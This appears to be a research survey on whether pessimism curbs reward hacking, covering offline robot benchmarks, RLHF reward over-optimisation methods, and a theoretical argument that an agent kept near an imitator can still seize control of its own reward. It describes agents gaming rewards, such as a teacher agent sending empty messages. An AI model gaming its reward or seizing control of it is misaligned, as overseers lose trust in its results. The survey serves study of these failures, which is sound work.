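### Robots that fall and robots that don't

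The larger experiments used about 16,000 trained agents and five algorithms. Two of these are provably pessimistic. One, adversarially trained actor critic (ATAC), learns value estimates that rank the agent's policy as low as possible relative to the recorded behaviour while still roughly fitting the log. The other, PSPI, is closely related. The remaining three are conservative Q-learning, implicit Q-learning and the decision transformer, a network that predicts actions from recent history and a target return. The D4RL tests used the hopper, a two-legged walker and a running robot called halfcheetah, with five logs of different quality for each. These are ATAC's scores on eight of the 15 logs, averaged over ten training runs:

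| Log | Recorded policy | Imitation | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random | 1.2 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker, medium | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Walker, replay | 14.8 | 19.3 | 85.7 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 42.3 |
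| Halfcheetah, medium | 40.7 | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| Halfcheetah, medium and expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| Halfcheetah, expert | 88.1 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

Hopper and walker runs end when the robot falls, so in most of their logs, longer runs have higher true returns. Li and colleagues call this *length bias*. On the medium hopper log, the score is almost proportional to the length of the run. A pessimistic agent learns to keep the run going because the log has no data on what follows a fall. The recorded policy stayed up for 457 steps on average, and ATAC with the negated reward stayed up for 998 of a possible 1,000.

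However, the hopper must move forward as well as stay upright. On the random hopper log, the recorded policy fell after 22 steps, while ATAC with the negated reward lasted 959. ATAC scored only 30.5, a third of its score on the medium log, where it survived about as long. The difference must come mostly from forward speed, about which a policy can learn little from the random log.

The replay logs contain the behaviour of many policies, so they include many ways to stay upright, some much slower than others. On these logs, the agents with wrong rewards beat imitation but fell well short of the agents with the true reward. Wide data usually helps, but it can hurt in this way when the reward is wrong.

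Every Halfcheetah run lasts 1,000 steps, so staying inside the data doesn't separate good behaviour from bad, and the wrong rewards mostly gave results close to imitation. The expert log differs only in that its behaviour is already good. In the log that mixes medium and expert runs, an algorithm can choose between better and worse behaviour. There, ATAC with the negated reward scored 41.0, well below the log's average of 64.4 and almost exactly the 40.7 of the medium policy on its own. It had hacked the wrong reward by selecting the worse half of the log, without needing to leave the data's support.

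### Two conditions on the robot results

For the wrong-reward runs, Li and colleagues filtered the hopper and walker logs to remove every transition in which the robot falls. Otherwise, an agent could fall and still stay within the data. They thus used the data to tell the algorithm not to fall.

Li and colleagues also ran a control with the true reward and the falls removed. ATAC's score on the random hopper log then rose from 5.6 to 18.8, so removing the falls explains much of its apparent gain from wrong rewards there. On the medium log, the control scored 88.1, closer to the 94.0 that zero rewards gave. Removing the falls is also enough to explain conservative Q-learning's low score with zero rewards on the medium walker log. It scored 81.4 on the original log, 2.1 with the true reward and the falls removed, and 2.0 with zero rewards. Li and colleagues suggest that learning may become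 less stable when no record marks the end of a run.

The other condition is that the pessimism parameters were tuned with true scores. For each log and each kind of reward, the researchers tried up to four settings, picked the one with the best true score, and trained ten new agents with it. In ATAC, a parameter $\beta$ sets how closely the value estimates must fit the log, so a smaller $\beta$ means more pessimism. The best $\beta$ was 0.1 or 1, the two most pessimistic options, on 14 of the 15 logs with the negated reward and on eight with the true reward. Misleading rewards seem to need more pessimism, and a designer who has only the misleading reward can't use true scores to find out how much.

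Li and colleagues suggest that benchmark authors train each algorithm on wrong rewards as well, and compute the estimated positive bias

$$\frac{J^*}{\max\{J^*-\min(J_{\text{zero}},J_{\text{random}},J_{\text{negated}}),\,0\}}$$

where $J^*$ is an estimate of the best possible return. If we set $J^*$ to 100, ATAC gives about 12 for the medium hopper log and 1.7 for halfcheetah's mixture of medium and expert runs. The estimate depends on the algorithm as well as the data, since conservative Q-learning, whose worst score on the same hopper log was 36.9, gives 1.6.

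### Tasks with a goal

In Meta-World, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm handles objects, good runs are short, so the length bias has to work differently. Li and colleagues marked success as the end of a run, which in the theory counts as staying at the goal forever. Failed runs stop after 500 steps, with no record of what comes next. This set-up creates a positive bias that the original benchmark's data generally lack, because the original has no such marker and every run lasts 500 steps.

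In the experiments, the true reward was rescaled to lie between −1 and 0, so the negated reward lies between 0 and 1 and favours long, unsuccessful runs. With the paper's discount factor of 0.998, a failed run can collect up to 316 points in 500 steps. ATAC's settings allow a value as low as −1,000 for the state where the records stop, which 500 steps of discounting shrink to about −367. A failed run can therefore have a total value of about −51, while a successful run's value is never below zero. This works only if the algorithm carries the low value back through 500 steps of the log.

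ATAC often succeeded with the wrong reward. A robot arm trained by imitation inserted a peg in 58 per cent of tests, while one trained by ATAC did so in 82 per cent with the true reward, 88 per cent with zero rewards and 92 per cent with negated ones. Imitation reached a target point in 59 per cent of tests, and ATAC in 81 to 86 per cent with each of the four rewards. But imitation opened a drawer in 88 per cent of tests, while ATAC did so in 72 per cent with the true reward and 35 per cent with zero rewards. The paper attributes such gaps to overfitting or optimisation trouble over long tasks. Conservative Q-learning was robust to the wrong reward on a few tasks, such as closing a drawer, but its success rate on others was close to zero with any reward.

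### Deleting the unsafe records

The test closest to a designer's real problem used SafetyGymnasium, a set of navigation tasks in which a simulated point robot or car earns reward for the task and incurs a separate cost for unsafe behaviour. The reward is correct for the task but omits safety, which the designer also cares about. Li and colleagues deleted every transition with a nonzero cost from 16 logs and ran ATAC and PSPI on the rest, without giving either algorithm the cost. They compared the results with those of the best-performing specialised method for each task, which had the full log and a cost limit.

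By the benchmark's standard, ATAC was safe on nine of the 16 tasks, PSPI on six and the specialised methods on seven. Some margins were tiny, and the scores average only three training runs. Neither algorithm was safe on any of the four circling tasks, where their costs were 2.4 to 6 times the limit. Li and colleagues suspect that the logs for these tasks make safe behaviour hard to learn, since most of the specialised methods struggled too. The corollary also requires that a safe policy can stay within the remaining data, and deletion can remove paths that such a policy needs.

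The loss in task reward varied across tasks. ATAC earned 0.58 on one point-robot task where the specialised method earned 0.71, and its reward was slightly negative on the two tasks in which a car presses buttons. Still, an algorithm not designed for safety roughly matched methods that were, because someone had labelled the unsafe steps and removed them. This labelling is the same kind of work as marking out a trusted region.

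### Data that point the wrong way

In all these experiments, the protection came from decisions about the data, such as when to end a run, which transitions to delete and whose behaviour to record. Pessimism kept the agent close to the data those decisions produced. Zero, random and negated rewards are also cruder than anything a designer would seriously write. A plausible designed reward agrees with the true one much of the time, so the hopper's success with a negated reward is encouraging for plausible rewards too, but Li and colleagues didn't test one.

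Li and colleagues warn that the bias in logged data can also work against what its user wants, and that even the right reward then won't produce the right behaviour. Suppose a hospital's doctors never offered the better of two treatments to one group of patients. A pessimistic agent will avoid giving it to them, and a fairer reward won't change this, because no record shows the treatment's effect on that group. They mention gender and racial biases as examples, and note that relabelling the data with a different reward can't easily correct them.

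In the highway example, whether pessimism stops the agent from blocking the ramp depends on what the state includes. If a state consists only of positions and speeds, a policy that blocks the ramp never leaves the support of the data. Now suppose the state also includes how long each car has waited, and the longest recorded wait is 60 seconds. A car that waits 61 seconds is outside the data, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent would merge before then, even with average speed as its reward.

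## Does pessimism curb reward hacking in language models?

The designed reward for a language model is usually a reward model, since nobody can write a formula for a good summary. Unlike a formula, a reward model is trained on a fixed set of answers, so one can check whether a new answer resembles them.

### From comparisons to a score

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) describe the usual procedure in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first fine-tune a language model to imitate example answers. They then draw pairs of answers from it, ask people which is better, and fit a reward model to the choices. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores higher.

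The second stage assumes that the chance of a person preferring answer $a$ to answer $b$ depends on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(x,a)-R(x,b))}}$$

where $x$ is the prompt. Answers with equal rewards each win half the time, a lead of 1 point wins 73 per cent of comparisons, and a lead of 2 points wins 88 per cent. Training looks for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable.

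The third stage usually subtracts a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model, which serves as the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The penalty is the KL divergence between the two policies multiplied by a coefficient $\eta$, and the best policy under it has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\eta}$$

Suppose the reference policy gives a certain bad answer once in 10,000 times, and the reward model scores it 5 where every other answer scores 0. The best policy gives the bad answer 1.5 per cent of the time with $\eta = 1$ and 69 per cent of the time with $\eta = 0.5$. The penalty slows the move towards a rare, high-scoring answer just as much when the answer is good as when it is overrated.

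### The score that rises and the score that falls

To see when training on a reward model stops helping, researchers need to measure the true reward often, and human ratings are too expensive for that. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. The gold model labels pairs of answers, a smaller proxy model learns from those labels, and the language model trains on the proxy's scores. The gold model then scores the language model's answers, and these scores are not used in training.

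As training went on, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. This is *over-optimisation*, and Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models and more data reduce it. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, point out that developers often can't afford these. Strictly, reward hacking means the policy ends up worse than the reference policy, which happens later in the decline, if at all. Most papers use the term interchangeably with over-optimisation.

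### Asking several reward models

A language model's next state is the text so far plus the token (a word or piece of a word) it has chosen, so the transition is certain. The penalties of MOPO and MOReL would therefore have no transition uncertainty to measure. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* that the uncertain quantity is the reward.

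Coste and colleagues (2023) borrowed the ensemble for this purpose. They trained several reward models and combined the scores in three ways: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple $\lambda$ of the variance. The last two rules, which are pessimistic, reduced reward hacking, but they did not explain which rule to use or how large $\lambda$ should be.

Hahami and colleagues derive all three rules from one formula. Imagine an adversary who may replace the ensemble's distribution of scores with a worse one, but pays $\eta$ for each unit of KL divergence between the two. The lowest net reward the adversary can reach is

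$$\tilde r = -\eta \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-r/\eta}\right]$$

where the average runs over the ensemble. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, this equals $\mu - \sigma^2/2\eta$, which is the variance rule with $\lambda = 1/2\eta$. Suppose ten reward models score an answer, and eight give it 1 while two give it −1. The mean is 0.6 and the variance is 0.64.

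| $\eta$ | Adversary's formula | Mean minus $\sigma^2/2\eta$ |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −2.60 |
| Close to 0 | −1.00 | Falls without limit |

The formula's value moves from the ensemble's mean score to its lowest as the adversary's penalty shrinks. The variance rule fails at small $\eta$, where it gives the answer a reward far below the ensemble's lowest score.

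The pessimism in this derivation comes from the decision to guard against the worst case, which is reasonable when a strong optimiser will search for the ensemble's mistakes. Uncertainty alone doesn't call for it. When Hahami and colleagues do a Bayesian calculation without an adversary, they get the same expression with the signs reversed, so that in the normal case uncertainty adds $\sigma^2/2\eta$ to the reward. For simplicity, they use the same $\eta$ for the adversary and for the KL penalty on the policy, though they acknowledge that the two have distinct roles. A developer who halves the KL penalty therefore doubles the penalty on variance. The paper is theoretical, so nobody yet knows whether this default works well on a real language model.

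The uncertainty estimates are also poor. With five reward models, the estimated variance is typically off by about 71 per cent. The labels make this worse because the data record each pair as a single win, whether 51 or 99 per cent of people would agree on it.

Eisenstein and colleagues found in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, because the members can share errors. Dai and colleagues later tested ensembles of four reward models that differed only in their random seeds. When they penalized the reward by the variance among the four scores, the language model's answers grew almost to the maximum length, as they did with a single reward model and no penalty. The answers stayed shorter when the lowest of the four scores was the reward. If all four models gave higher scores to long answers, that would explain why the variance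 penalty didn't keep answers short.

### Keeping to the tokens in the data

Dai and colleagues looked for a signal that doesn't depend on disagreement. Their method, behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO), treats the reward model's training answers as the log in offline learning. The behaviour policy $\beta$ gives the probability of each next token in those answers, and the Bellman backup changes to

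$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow \begin{cases} r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\left[Q(s',a')\right] & \text{if } \beta(a|s) > 0\\[2pt] Q_{\min} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $s$ is the prompt and the text so far, $a$ is the next token, and $Q_{\min}$ is at or below the lowest value any text could have. A token outside the support gets the worst possible value, so the policy learns not to produce it. Tokens inside the support keep their ordinary values once the policy has stopped using the others. Conservative Q-learning, by contrast, can lower the value of a well-supported action too. Dai and colleagues prove that their rule improves the policy at every step until it reaches the best policy within the support. The proof covers exact updates, not the approximate ones in their experiments.

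Taken literally, the rule would never apply because, as Ackermann and colleagues note, a language model's final layer gives every token a positive probability ($\beta(a|s) > 0$). Dai and colleagues instead count a token as supported if its probability exceeds 0.0001, which is about three times what it would get if all 32,000 tokens in a vocabulary were equally likely. Thresholds from 0.0001 down to 0.000001 worked well, while 0.001 and 0.0000001 both slowed the improvement. A threshold of 0.001 probably excludes some reasonable tokens, and 0.0000001 lets through tokens that the reward model can't score reliably.

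Estimating $\beta$ takes little extra computation. A reward model is normally a language model whose token-predicting output layer has been replaced by one that produces a score. Dai and colleagues keep both layers and train the network to score answers and to predict their next tokens, which provides the estimate of $\beta$. This hardly changes the network's accuracy as a reward model.

To check whether support matters, they collected answers from a language model as it trained on a proxy reward without any penalty. They paired each with the original model's answer to the same prompt and measured how often the proxy and gold models preferred the same one. The proxy and gold models agreed 75.91 per cent of the time when the trained model's answer contained only supported tokens, but only 58.10 per cent when it contained at least one unsupported token, not far above the 50 per cent expected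 by chance. Two more runs gave 71.56 against 62.25 per cent and 74.81 against 59.01 per cent.

The drop is large and repeats, but length may account for part of it. If each token had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsupported, 10 per cent of 100-token answers and 39 per cent of 500-token answers would contain an unsupported token. Unsupported answers are therefore likely to be longer, and this kind of training tends to produce long answers when it goes wrong. The proxy also picked the wrong winner about a quarter of the time on supported answers. Rewards are more reliable for supported answers, but a policy can still exploit the remaining errors.

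In the main experiments, a 7-billion-parameter language model trained on proxy reward models of three sizes, all smaller than the 8-billion-parameter gold model. With all three proxies, BSPO's gold score kept rising and finished highest, while most of the other methods over-optimised. As their gold scores began to fall, their number of unsupported tokens per answer climbed sharply.

Dai and colleagues also compared BSPO with KL penalties of several strengths. BSPO's gold score kept rising at KL distances well beyond those where the KL-penalised policies began to over-optimise. They argue that a KL penalty limits distance from the starting policy, which doesn't match the region where the reward model is accurate, so a strong penalty excludes good answers that the reward model could score accurately and a weak one admits answers that it can't. However, BSPO's published algorithm also includes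 a KL term, so the experiments don't show that the support rule is enough by itself.

### Making the reward model pessimistic

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, change the reward model and leave the policy free. They begin with an ordinary reward model and fine-tune it by solving

$$\min_{r}\; \Big(V_r(\pi_{r,n}) - V_r(\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big) + c\,\mathcal{L}(r)$$

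Here $\pi_{r,n}$ is the policy that draws $n$ answers from the fine-tuned language model and returns the one with the highest reward $r$, $V_r$ is a policy's average reward under $r$, and $\mathcal{L}(r)$ measures how badly $r$ predicts the recorded human choices. In each round, the method finds the answers that the current reward model rates best out of 64, lowers their reward relative to the reference policy's answers, and checks the result against the human choices. This check keeps the reward model from becoming pessimistic about every answer. Conservative Q-learning has the same structure, with the backup error in place of $\mathcal{L}(r)$.

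Xu and colleagues prove that the resulting policy does nearly as well as any best-of-$n$ policy that the data cover, if the network can represent the true reward. The bound is very loose. It contains the factor $(1+e^{R})^2$, where rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$. With $R = 5$ and a million comparisons, the bound on the loss is at least about 23 points at 95 per cent confidence, although the loss can't exceed 10.

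Xu and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise online posts and used a 32-billion-parameter model to judge its summaries against human-written ones. Before reinforcement learning, the small model's summaries won 25.6 per cent of comparisons.

| Reward model | KL penalty | Wins against human summaries (%) | KL divergence from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2 | 9.2 |
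| Ordinary | No | 7.2 | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0 | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8 | 114.0 |

Without a KL penalty, the ordinary reward model led to reward hacking in the strict sense, since 7.2 is far below 25.6. The pessimistic reward model prevented this without any penalty on the policy, but its summaries weren't clearly better than the standard method's, since 40.8 and 40.2 are practically the same. On a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, the pessimistic model scored 98.3 and the standard method scored 91.8.

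Over a summary of 50 tokens, a KL divergence of 114 would make each token the policy writes about ten times as likely, on average, as it was under the reference model. The pessimistic training covered much smaller divergences, because taking the best of 64 answers makes any answer at most 64 times as likely as before, which limits the KL divergence from the sampled policy to 4.2. So the reward model learned to lower its scores for overrated answers close to the sampled policy, and on this task these corrections happened to work for distant answers too. The guarantee covers only best-of-$n$ policies, so the theory doesn't ensure that the same will happen elsewhere.

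### Caution when choosing among many answers

Xu and colleagues returned the best of several sampled answers during training. This method, called best-of-$N$, can also be used on its own, without changing the language model. Accuracy usually improves with $N$ at first and then falls, because a larger sample contains more strange answers with inflated scores.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, subtract a penalty for unfamiliar answers from the reward before choosing one. They adapted the penalty from *curiosity* methods in online learning, which reward an agent for reaching states that a network predicts badly. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of answers that the language model wrote for a set of training questions. The network's squared prediction error on a new answer measures the uncertainty. This measure needs no human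 labels and takes about as much computation as the reward.

The test used a 3-billion-parameter language model on three sets of questions with checkable answers. The predictor was trained only on the first set. Each cell shows two percentage accuracies, the best at any $N$ and then the one at $N = 512$.

| Choice by | School mathematics | Harder mathematics | Mixed reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3, then 71.5 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 17.3, then 1.7 |
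| Penalty alone | 81.3, then 80.3 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 22.9, then 22.1 |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6, then 81.1 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |

The penalty removed most of the decline on school mathematics. Yu and colleagues say accuracy there rises steadily with $N$, but their figures show it falling 1.5 points from its peak. On the other two sets, choosing the most typical answer, which uses the penalty alone, beat every rule that used the reward model. When a reward model is bad enough, the best pessimism can do is outweigh it completely. Similarly, pessimistic robot agents in the survival-instinct experiments did well with rewards of zero.

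Typical answers gave the final number in the fixed format the questions asked for, so the penalty also counts against answers that don't follow it. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution that ignored the format first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. Some of the gain may therefore come from better formatting rather than better reasoning.

Unexpectedly, a larger predictor had about half the prediction error on its training data but gave lower accuracy at $N = 512$, between 78.4 and 80.2 per cent, compared with 81.3 to 82.2 per cent for the small ones. Yu and colleagues suggest that it had also learned to predict strange answers well, so its errors no longer distinguished them from ordinary ones. Predicting the output of a random network, a common choice in curiosity research, was much less effective, reaching 74.9 per cent at best.

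Best-of-512 keeps the KL divergence from the original model below 6.2, yet accuracy on mixed reasoning still fell to 1.7 per cent. Xu and colleagues' summariser was fine at a divergence of 114. The tasks and reward models differ, so the comparison is rough, but distance from the reference policy is evidently a poor guide to harm unless one also knows how the reward model behaves at that distance.

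### Pessimism without a reward model

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. Solving the earlier best-policy formula for the reward gives $R(x,y) = \eta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$ plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. A developer can put this expression into the formula for human choices and fit the language model directly to the comparisons. Dai and colleagues regard over-optimisation in DPO as a separate problem, closer to overfitting, because no reward model scores newly generated answers. The symptom is similar, however. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) shows DPO's win rate rising for a few passes through the data and then dropping.

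Huang and colleagues (2024) made DPO pessimistic with a chi-squared penalty. Their guarantee needs only single-policy coverage, whereas plain DPO needs all-policy coverage. The guarantee assumes that the recorded answers come from the reference model, but developers often train small models on answers from larger commercial models whose probabilities they can't see.

Barla and colleagues avoid this assumption with an ensemble. They split the comparisons into $L$ parts and train a lightweight copy of the language model on each. During training, each copy infers a smaller gap in reward than the comparisons suggest. In the theory, the size of this reduction depends on comparison counts. If an answer won three of four comparisons, the formula for its win adds a margin of 1.10, and if it won 300 of 400, the margin is 0.02. To produce an answer, the method assigns each candidate the lowest probability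 from any copy, apart from a correction for each copy's overall scale, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

Suppose one copy gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 50, 40 and 10 per cent, and another gives 50, 10 and 40. Taking the lower probability for each answer gives 50, 10 and 10, which rescale to 71, 14 and 14 per cent. The combined policy therefore favours A, the answer on which the copies agree.

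The proof applies to tables of prompts and answers, and it requires a large ensemble. For 1,000 prompts with ten possible answers each, at 95 per cent confidence, it needs 51 copies. The experiments used only two or three, since each extra copy leaves less data for the others, and combined them one token at a time because combining whole answers would take too long. On an automatic benchmark, a Llama model trained this way beat its starting version in 76.1 per cent of comparisons, against 70.7 for the chi-squared method, and a Mistral model did so in 87.2 per cent, against 82.8. These scores come from each method's best epoch, so they don't reflect any loss from stopping at the wrong time. The training data came from many different models, as the method was designed for. Barla and colleagues say the gap narrows when the answers come from the reference model.

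### Moving the reward model instead

Ackermann and colleagues add no pessimism and leave the policy's KL penalty unchanged. They trace over-optimisation to a reward model that can't match human judgement on every answer, however many labels it has. Training fits the model to the answers in its training data, and as the policy changes, a different reward model would best fit the policy's new answers.

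Their method retrains the reward model on the old comparisons with new weights. If the current policy gives the winning answer three times as often as the original model did and the losing answer half as often, that comparison gets a weight of 1.5. Comparisons between answers the policy no longer gives get almost no weight. Retraining after every update would take too much compute, so they retrain in a few stages. They report better results than standard training and DPO on summarisation and chatbot tasks.

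A language model gives every answer some probability. This makes the word "support" meaningless for Dai and colleagues, but it helps here, because the weights are well defined only if the original model could have produced every answer the policy gives. The error bound still grows with the largest weight, so once the policy has moved far from the original model, its reward depends on a handful of old comparisons. Ackermann and colleagues can flatten the weights to limit this, which adds some bias. Their method extends the region where the reward is reliable only as far as the old answers reach, and a pessimistic method would have stopped the policy at the same point.

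### A larger model in place of people

Except for Yu and colleagues' tests on questions with checkable answers, all of these experiments use a gold model in place of human judgement. Usually the gold model both labels the proxy's training data and scores the final policy. The labels are then correct by construction, so the proxy's errors come from too little data or from answers unlike its training set, which are the errors offline pessimism was designed to address. This design can't reveal systematic errors in the labels. If the gold model overrates long answers, a policy that learns to ramble will count as an improvement, although a designer would call it reward hacking.

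Dai and colleagues did test proxies with 15 per cent label noise, and BSPO still came out ahead, with every method scoring lower than before. Noise of this kind resembles sampling error. They also acknowledge that human preferences vary more than a model's do. For a more realistic check, they trained a reward model on an existing set of preferences and let GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model, compare the results. These are the shares of comparisons that each policy won against the starting model, in per cent:

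| Method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 50.8 | 46.8 |
| Lowest of several reward models | 53.2 | 51.8 |
| BSPO | 57.5 | 61.5 |

The policy without a penalty fell below its starting point, the ensemble held roughly steady, and BSPO kept improving, so BSPO's advantage doesn't depend on the gold model. GPT-4o is still a language model, though, so any preference it shares with the reward model would go unnoticed. Exact answers are a safer standard for mathematics questions, but summaries and advice don't have them.

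## When does staying near the data fail to protect?

How well a pessimistic method protects an agent depends on the data or policy it keeps the agent near. For a language model, this is usually a reference policy, a network trained to predict what people write. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that an agent can stay close to such a network and still do things that none of those people would do.

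### Close to the imitator, far from the person

Suppose a trusted person never takes a certain action, but a network trained to imitate them takes it once in 200 times. An agent that copies the network exactly has zero KL divergence from it, and the person's divergence from the network is only 0.005. But the agent's divergence from the person is infinite, because the agent sometimes takes an action the person never takes.

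Ordinary training penalises a predictive model heavily for giving a low probability to something people do, but only slightly for giving a small probability to something they never do. So training makes the person's divergence from the model small, but a small divergence in that direction doesn't protect against the model's overestimates. An optimiser can then find the actions to which the model gives a little too much probability.

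Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an idealised imitator called Solomonoff induction. The imitator treats every computer program as a hypothesis about how the person behaves, gives a program of $n$ bits a prior weight of $2^{-n}$, and updates those weights as it observes the person. The theorem shows that after an event $E$ that has never happened before, there is a policy with nearly the highest possible reward whose KL divergence from the imitator is small, however safely the person behaved.

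The proof pairs each program with an altered copy. The copy behaves like the original until $E$ happens, and from then on it maximises the agent's reward. It needs only $\Delta$ extra bits, which describe the event, the reward, a target score and a search procedure, so its prior weight is at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the original's. Before $E$, both versions make the same predictions, so no amount of data can favour one over the other. When $E$ arrives, the imitator therefore still gives a probability of about $2^{-\Delta}$ or more to the idea that this person will now maximise the reward. The agent can adopt that behaviour at a cost of

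$$\mathrm{KL} \;\le\; \Delta \ln 2$$

If $\Delta$ is 20 bits, the imitator assigns the switch a probability of about one in a million, and switching adds at most 13.9 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms) to the agent's KL divergence from the imitator. The switch adds this only once, however long the task continues. The agent can also imitate the person faithfully until $E$ happens, leaving its whole KL limit available for that moment.

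More training data doesn't weaken the bound directly, because the number of observations doesn't appear in it. Data help only by using up simple events, so that the next unprecedented one takes more bits to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come eventually grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. It eventually grows more slowly even than the logarithm of the logarithm of time, which gains only one bit between step $10^{12}$ and step $10^{24}$. This happens because some enormous numbers have very short descriptions, so the arrival of a particular time step can be a simple event even at a very late date. The paper compares this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous data sets.

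The theorem matters only if nearly maximal reward is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that gets the highest score by seizing control of its own reward. The size of $\Delta$ also matters. A search procedure takes a good deal of code, and at 300 bits the bound would be 208 nats. A limit of 20 nats over the agent's whole life would then rule out the policy that the theorem constructs, and Cohen and colleagues accept that a fairly tight lifetime limit would work. But developers usually measure the divergence per answer or per token. Xu and colleagues' standard summariser diverged by 9.2 nats on one summary. At that rate, if it wrote its summaries in one continuous history, the total would pass 208 nats by the 23rd.

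Real networks aren't Solomonoff inductors, which no computer can run exactly. But Cohen and colleagues treat these inductors as a model of extremely careful, open-minded prediction, and conclude that if they fail, anyone whose systems are becoming more careful and open-minded should worry.

### A teacher who says nothing

To test whether this happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play the teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral, an open language model that was nearly state of the art at the time, played the student and was also the agent's reference policy. A small classifier scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and that score was the agent's reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

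A fixed KL penalty per token was hard to tune. Once the agent found a rewarding strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a stronger penalty stopped the agent from learning at all. The researchers instead built a policy whose total KL over the whole conversation could not exceed a set budget of either 10 or 20 nats.

With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to send empty messages. An empty message from the teacher tended to draw an empty reply from the student, which the classifier scored as neutral, at 0.5. Empty replies take up few tokens, so many fit into one conversation, and the agent changed from double to single line spacing to fit in more. It used most of its budget on the first few silent turns. After that, the reference model also predicted silence, so the agent could continue using almost no more of its budget. With 10 nats, the agent couldn't force this outcome every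 time, but it used nearly all its budget trying and partly succeeded.

GPT-3.5-turbo, an older language model, rated the reference model's teaching better than the 20-nat agent's in 88.7 per cent of paired conversations and better than the 10-nat agent's in 84.7 per cent. By this measure, the trained agents had hacked their reward in the strict sense, since they did worse than the reference policy.

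A policy that always did something the reference model does once in 22,026 times would have a divergence of 10 nats from that model. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 of the real conversations in Mixtral's training data has a teacher who repeatedly responds to a student with silence. They infer that the agent diverged more from the people who wrote the data than from the model that imitates them, although they couldn't measure its divergence from the people.

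Cohen and colleagues also doubled the length of the conversation without changing the total budget, which halved the average allowance per token. Empty messages were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. A low divergence per token is therefore not very reassuring when conversations are long, and they advise developers to track the total divergence.

The researchers say only that their experiment supports the claims that an imitator gives some probability to simple behaviour its demonstrators wouldn't show, and that reinforcement learning can amplify it. The experiment doesn't test the claim that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple because they maximise reward, since silence is simple for other reasons. The outcome was also bad teaching, which is far less severe than the catastrophe in the theory. The evidence comes from one reference model,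 one crude reward and six trained agents, after the researchers discarded a seventh that had learned too little.

The experiment is also relevant to support rules such as BSPO's, which forbids any token whose estimated probability is below 0.0001. Such a rule could block the first silent turn if the reference model gave it a low enough probability. It would not block the later ones, because by then the model gives silence a high probability.

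### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is a different kind of reference policy, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, had designed earlier. The imitator keeps a set $\mathcal{M}_\alpha$ of the models of the person that it still takes seriously. A model belongs to the set if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of all models at least as likely as it, including itself. The imitator then gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models assigns:

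$$\nu_\alpha(a) = \min_{\nu\,\in\,\mathcal{M}_\alpha} \nu(a)$$

When the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks the person to choose with the remaining probability.

Barla and colleagues' ensemble for direct preference optimisation takes the same minimum, but then rescales it so that the probabilities sum to 100 per cent. In the earlier example, this turned 50, 10 and 10 per cent for answers A, B and C into 71, 14 and 14. The help-seeking imitator would keep the original percentages and ask the person the remaining 30 per cent of the time.

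If the true model of the person is in the set, $\nu_\alpha(a)$ can't be higher than the person's real probability of taking action $a$. An agent's KL divergence from the imitator is therefore at least as large as its divergence from the person, so a budget measured against the imitator is at least as strict as one measured against the person. If the person would never take some action, the imitator gives it a probability of zero, and no finite budget allows it. This argument fails after rescaling, because B's 14 per cent is higher than the 10 per cent that one of the two models gives it, and that model may be the true one.

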